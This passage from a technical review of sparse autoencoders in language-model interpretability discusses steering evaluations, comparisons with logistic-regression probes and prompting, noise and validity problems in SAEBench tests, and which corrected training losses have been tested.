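RAVEL itself may help the baselines, because it learns which latents to replace and can pick a set that together makes the right edit even if no single latent represents the attribute. The paper considers the related objection that SAEs may learn features collectively, and responds that when probes used five latents, the best baseline was still only 3–8% worse than the trained SAE. However, users who label and steer individual latents need each latent to be meaningful by itself.

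The paper also found that after 10% of training, the atoms of an ordinary JumpReLU SAE had moved little from their random start, but the SAE already explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. If many atoms stay near their start, separate runs will end with different atoms. Good reconstruction would then be weak evidence of which directions the SAE has learned.

### Do interpretable features steer better?

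A steering test adds a latent's atom to the model's activations and checks whether the output changes as the latent's label implies. This tests both whether the model responds to the direction and whether the label is right. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared steering results with interpretability scores for 90 SAEs, trained using five standard types at six sparsity levels on each of three language models.

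Each SAE was used to steer the model towards 100 concepts described by its latents' labels. A language model then judged whether the text expressed the concept, followed the original instruction and read fluently. The rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.30, so the SAE with the higher interpretability score in a pair also steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and disappeared at higher L0.

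Wrong labels may cause part of this correlation. If a latent's label is wrong, the latent gets a low interpretability score and steering towards that label fails, even if the latent represents a real feature.

Many latents hardly affect the output, so Wang and colleagues selected those that most changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This raised steering scores by 53% compared with the best earlier selection method. Among the selected latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering was about zero. So a loss that makes latents easier to describe can't be expected to make these latents steer better.

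Good steering doesn't prove that a latent is faithful either. In the causal audit, an atom steered a feature that its latent never detected. The absorbed "dog" atom would also steer well, because it adds both the "animal" and "dog" features, and both are present when an input mentions a dog.

### SAEs against simpler methods

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) summarises three comparisons from early 2025 in which SAEs did worse than other methods. Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers trained on SAE latents did worse than plain logistic regression on the activations, including when data were scarce or labels were noisy. In AxBench, a steering benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that prompting the model, or adding the difference between two average activations, worked better than SAE latents. Google DeepMind's interpretability team got similar results on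 a safety-related probing task and made SAE research a lower priority.

The steering result is the less settled of the two. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford web page, mentions a published reply to AxBench whose title states that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. The large gain from selecting latents also suggests that early comparisons understated what SAEs can do. But Wang and colleagues compared SAEs only with one another, so their result doesn't show that SAEs now beat prompting.

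An SAE doing worse than a simple probe is limited evidence about whether its features are true. The probe is trained on labels to find the best direction for one task, while the SAE's directions are fixed before the task is chosen. Even the true dictionary could do worse than a probe if the label combines several features. SynthSAEBench reproduces the poor probing results on artificial data, so they can occur even when activations are sparse sums of features. A simple probe is still the default choice, though, for someone who has labels and wants a classifier.

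SAEs also have uses other than steering and classification. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) compares benchmarks for language models by the sets of latents that their questions activate. Two benchmarks with similar sets probably test similar abilities, so developers can look for redundant questions without running many models. The SAE has to encode questions consistently for this to work, but its individual latents don't have to be true features. An SAE with a frozen random encoder would be an informative comparison here too.

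### How reliable are the benchmarks?

Most claims of better SAEs rest on SAEBench, so errors in its tests affect nearly every comparison of losses. Chanin ran its tests five times on the same public SAE, changing only the random seed. The last column below gives the smallest difference between two single runs that would be significant at the 95% level:

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
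|---|---|---|
| Probing with 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, changing the intended attribute | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Cui and colleagues' weighted SAE raised interpretability scores by only about 1 point in each of the last two layers of Pythia-160M. If those scores were about as noisy as SAEBench's, the gains could be noise.

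The last two tests in the table have more serious problems than noise. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on biased data, such as data where all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears after switching off the gender latents. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents for one class and checks whether classifiers for other classes still work. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer.

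Chanin then tested the benchmarks on 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. At 10 latents, TPP scores did not correlate with how well an SAE's directions matched the true ones. The correlation for SCR was 0.65 at 10 latents but −0.64 at 500. Even at 10, a perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Sparse probing tracked the true directions better, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.76 for single features. But at 16 latents, nearly every SAE classified single features with over 99% accuracy, although their direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

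These findings weaken some of the evidence for corrected losses. SCR was the only downstream task in *Aligned Training*, and the Matryoshka SAEs' advantage at isolating concepts came from the same kind of test as TPP. The iSAE and SAEs finetuned on KL divergence did poorly at removing misleading correlations, but those results deserve equally little weight.

Small differences between losses are hard to measure even with the better tests. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each with three seeds. The variants differed by more than chance on only 7 of 34 metrics, and four of those measured reconstruction. The other three were the 113-dataset probing test with one and with five latents, and RAVEL's combined score. On many of the other 27 metrics, a different variant scored best with each seed.

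Differences in code can be mistaken for effects of the loss, so a comparison between two losses is convincing only if everything else in the code is the same. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, compared two SAEs whose losses were mathematically identical but whose published implementations differed in five details, including the initial scale of the atoms. At one stage of matching these details, the SAEs explained 82.8% and 84.6% of the variance, a gap more than 16 times the typical variation between seeds. Once all five details matched, the gap was 0.03 percentage points and no longer significant.

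Barez and colleagues list evaluation and benchmarking among the field's open problems.

### Which corrections have faced which tests

Nobody appears to have tested any corrected loss with the causal audit, a knockoff test or the random baselines on real activations. In the table below, a dash means that none of the studies discussed has tried that combination of loss and test. "Concept labels" includes probing and other tests that use labelled data.

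| Correction | Known features | Causal audit | Concept labels | Knockoffs | Agreement between seeds | Random baselines | Steering or editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | yes | – | yes | – | scores only | – | yes |
| Archetypal SAE | – | – | yes | – | yes | – | – |
| Aligned training | – | – | SCR only | – | yes | – | – |
| iSAE | yes | – | yes | – | yes | – | – |
| Group bias adaptation | yes | – | absorption only | – | yes | – | – |
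| p-annealing | – | – | board states | – | – | – | – |
| Weighted SAE | yes, latents unmatched | – | yes | – | – | – | – |
| End-to-end SAE | – | – | yes | – | yes | – | size of effect only |
| Short KL finetune | – | – | yes | – | – | – | yes |
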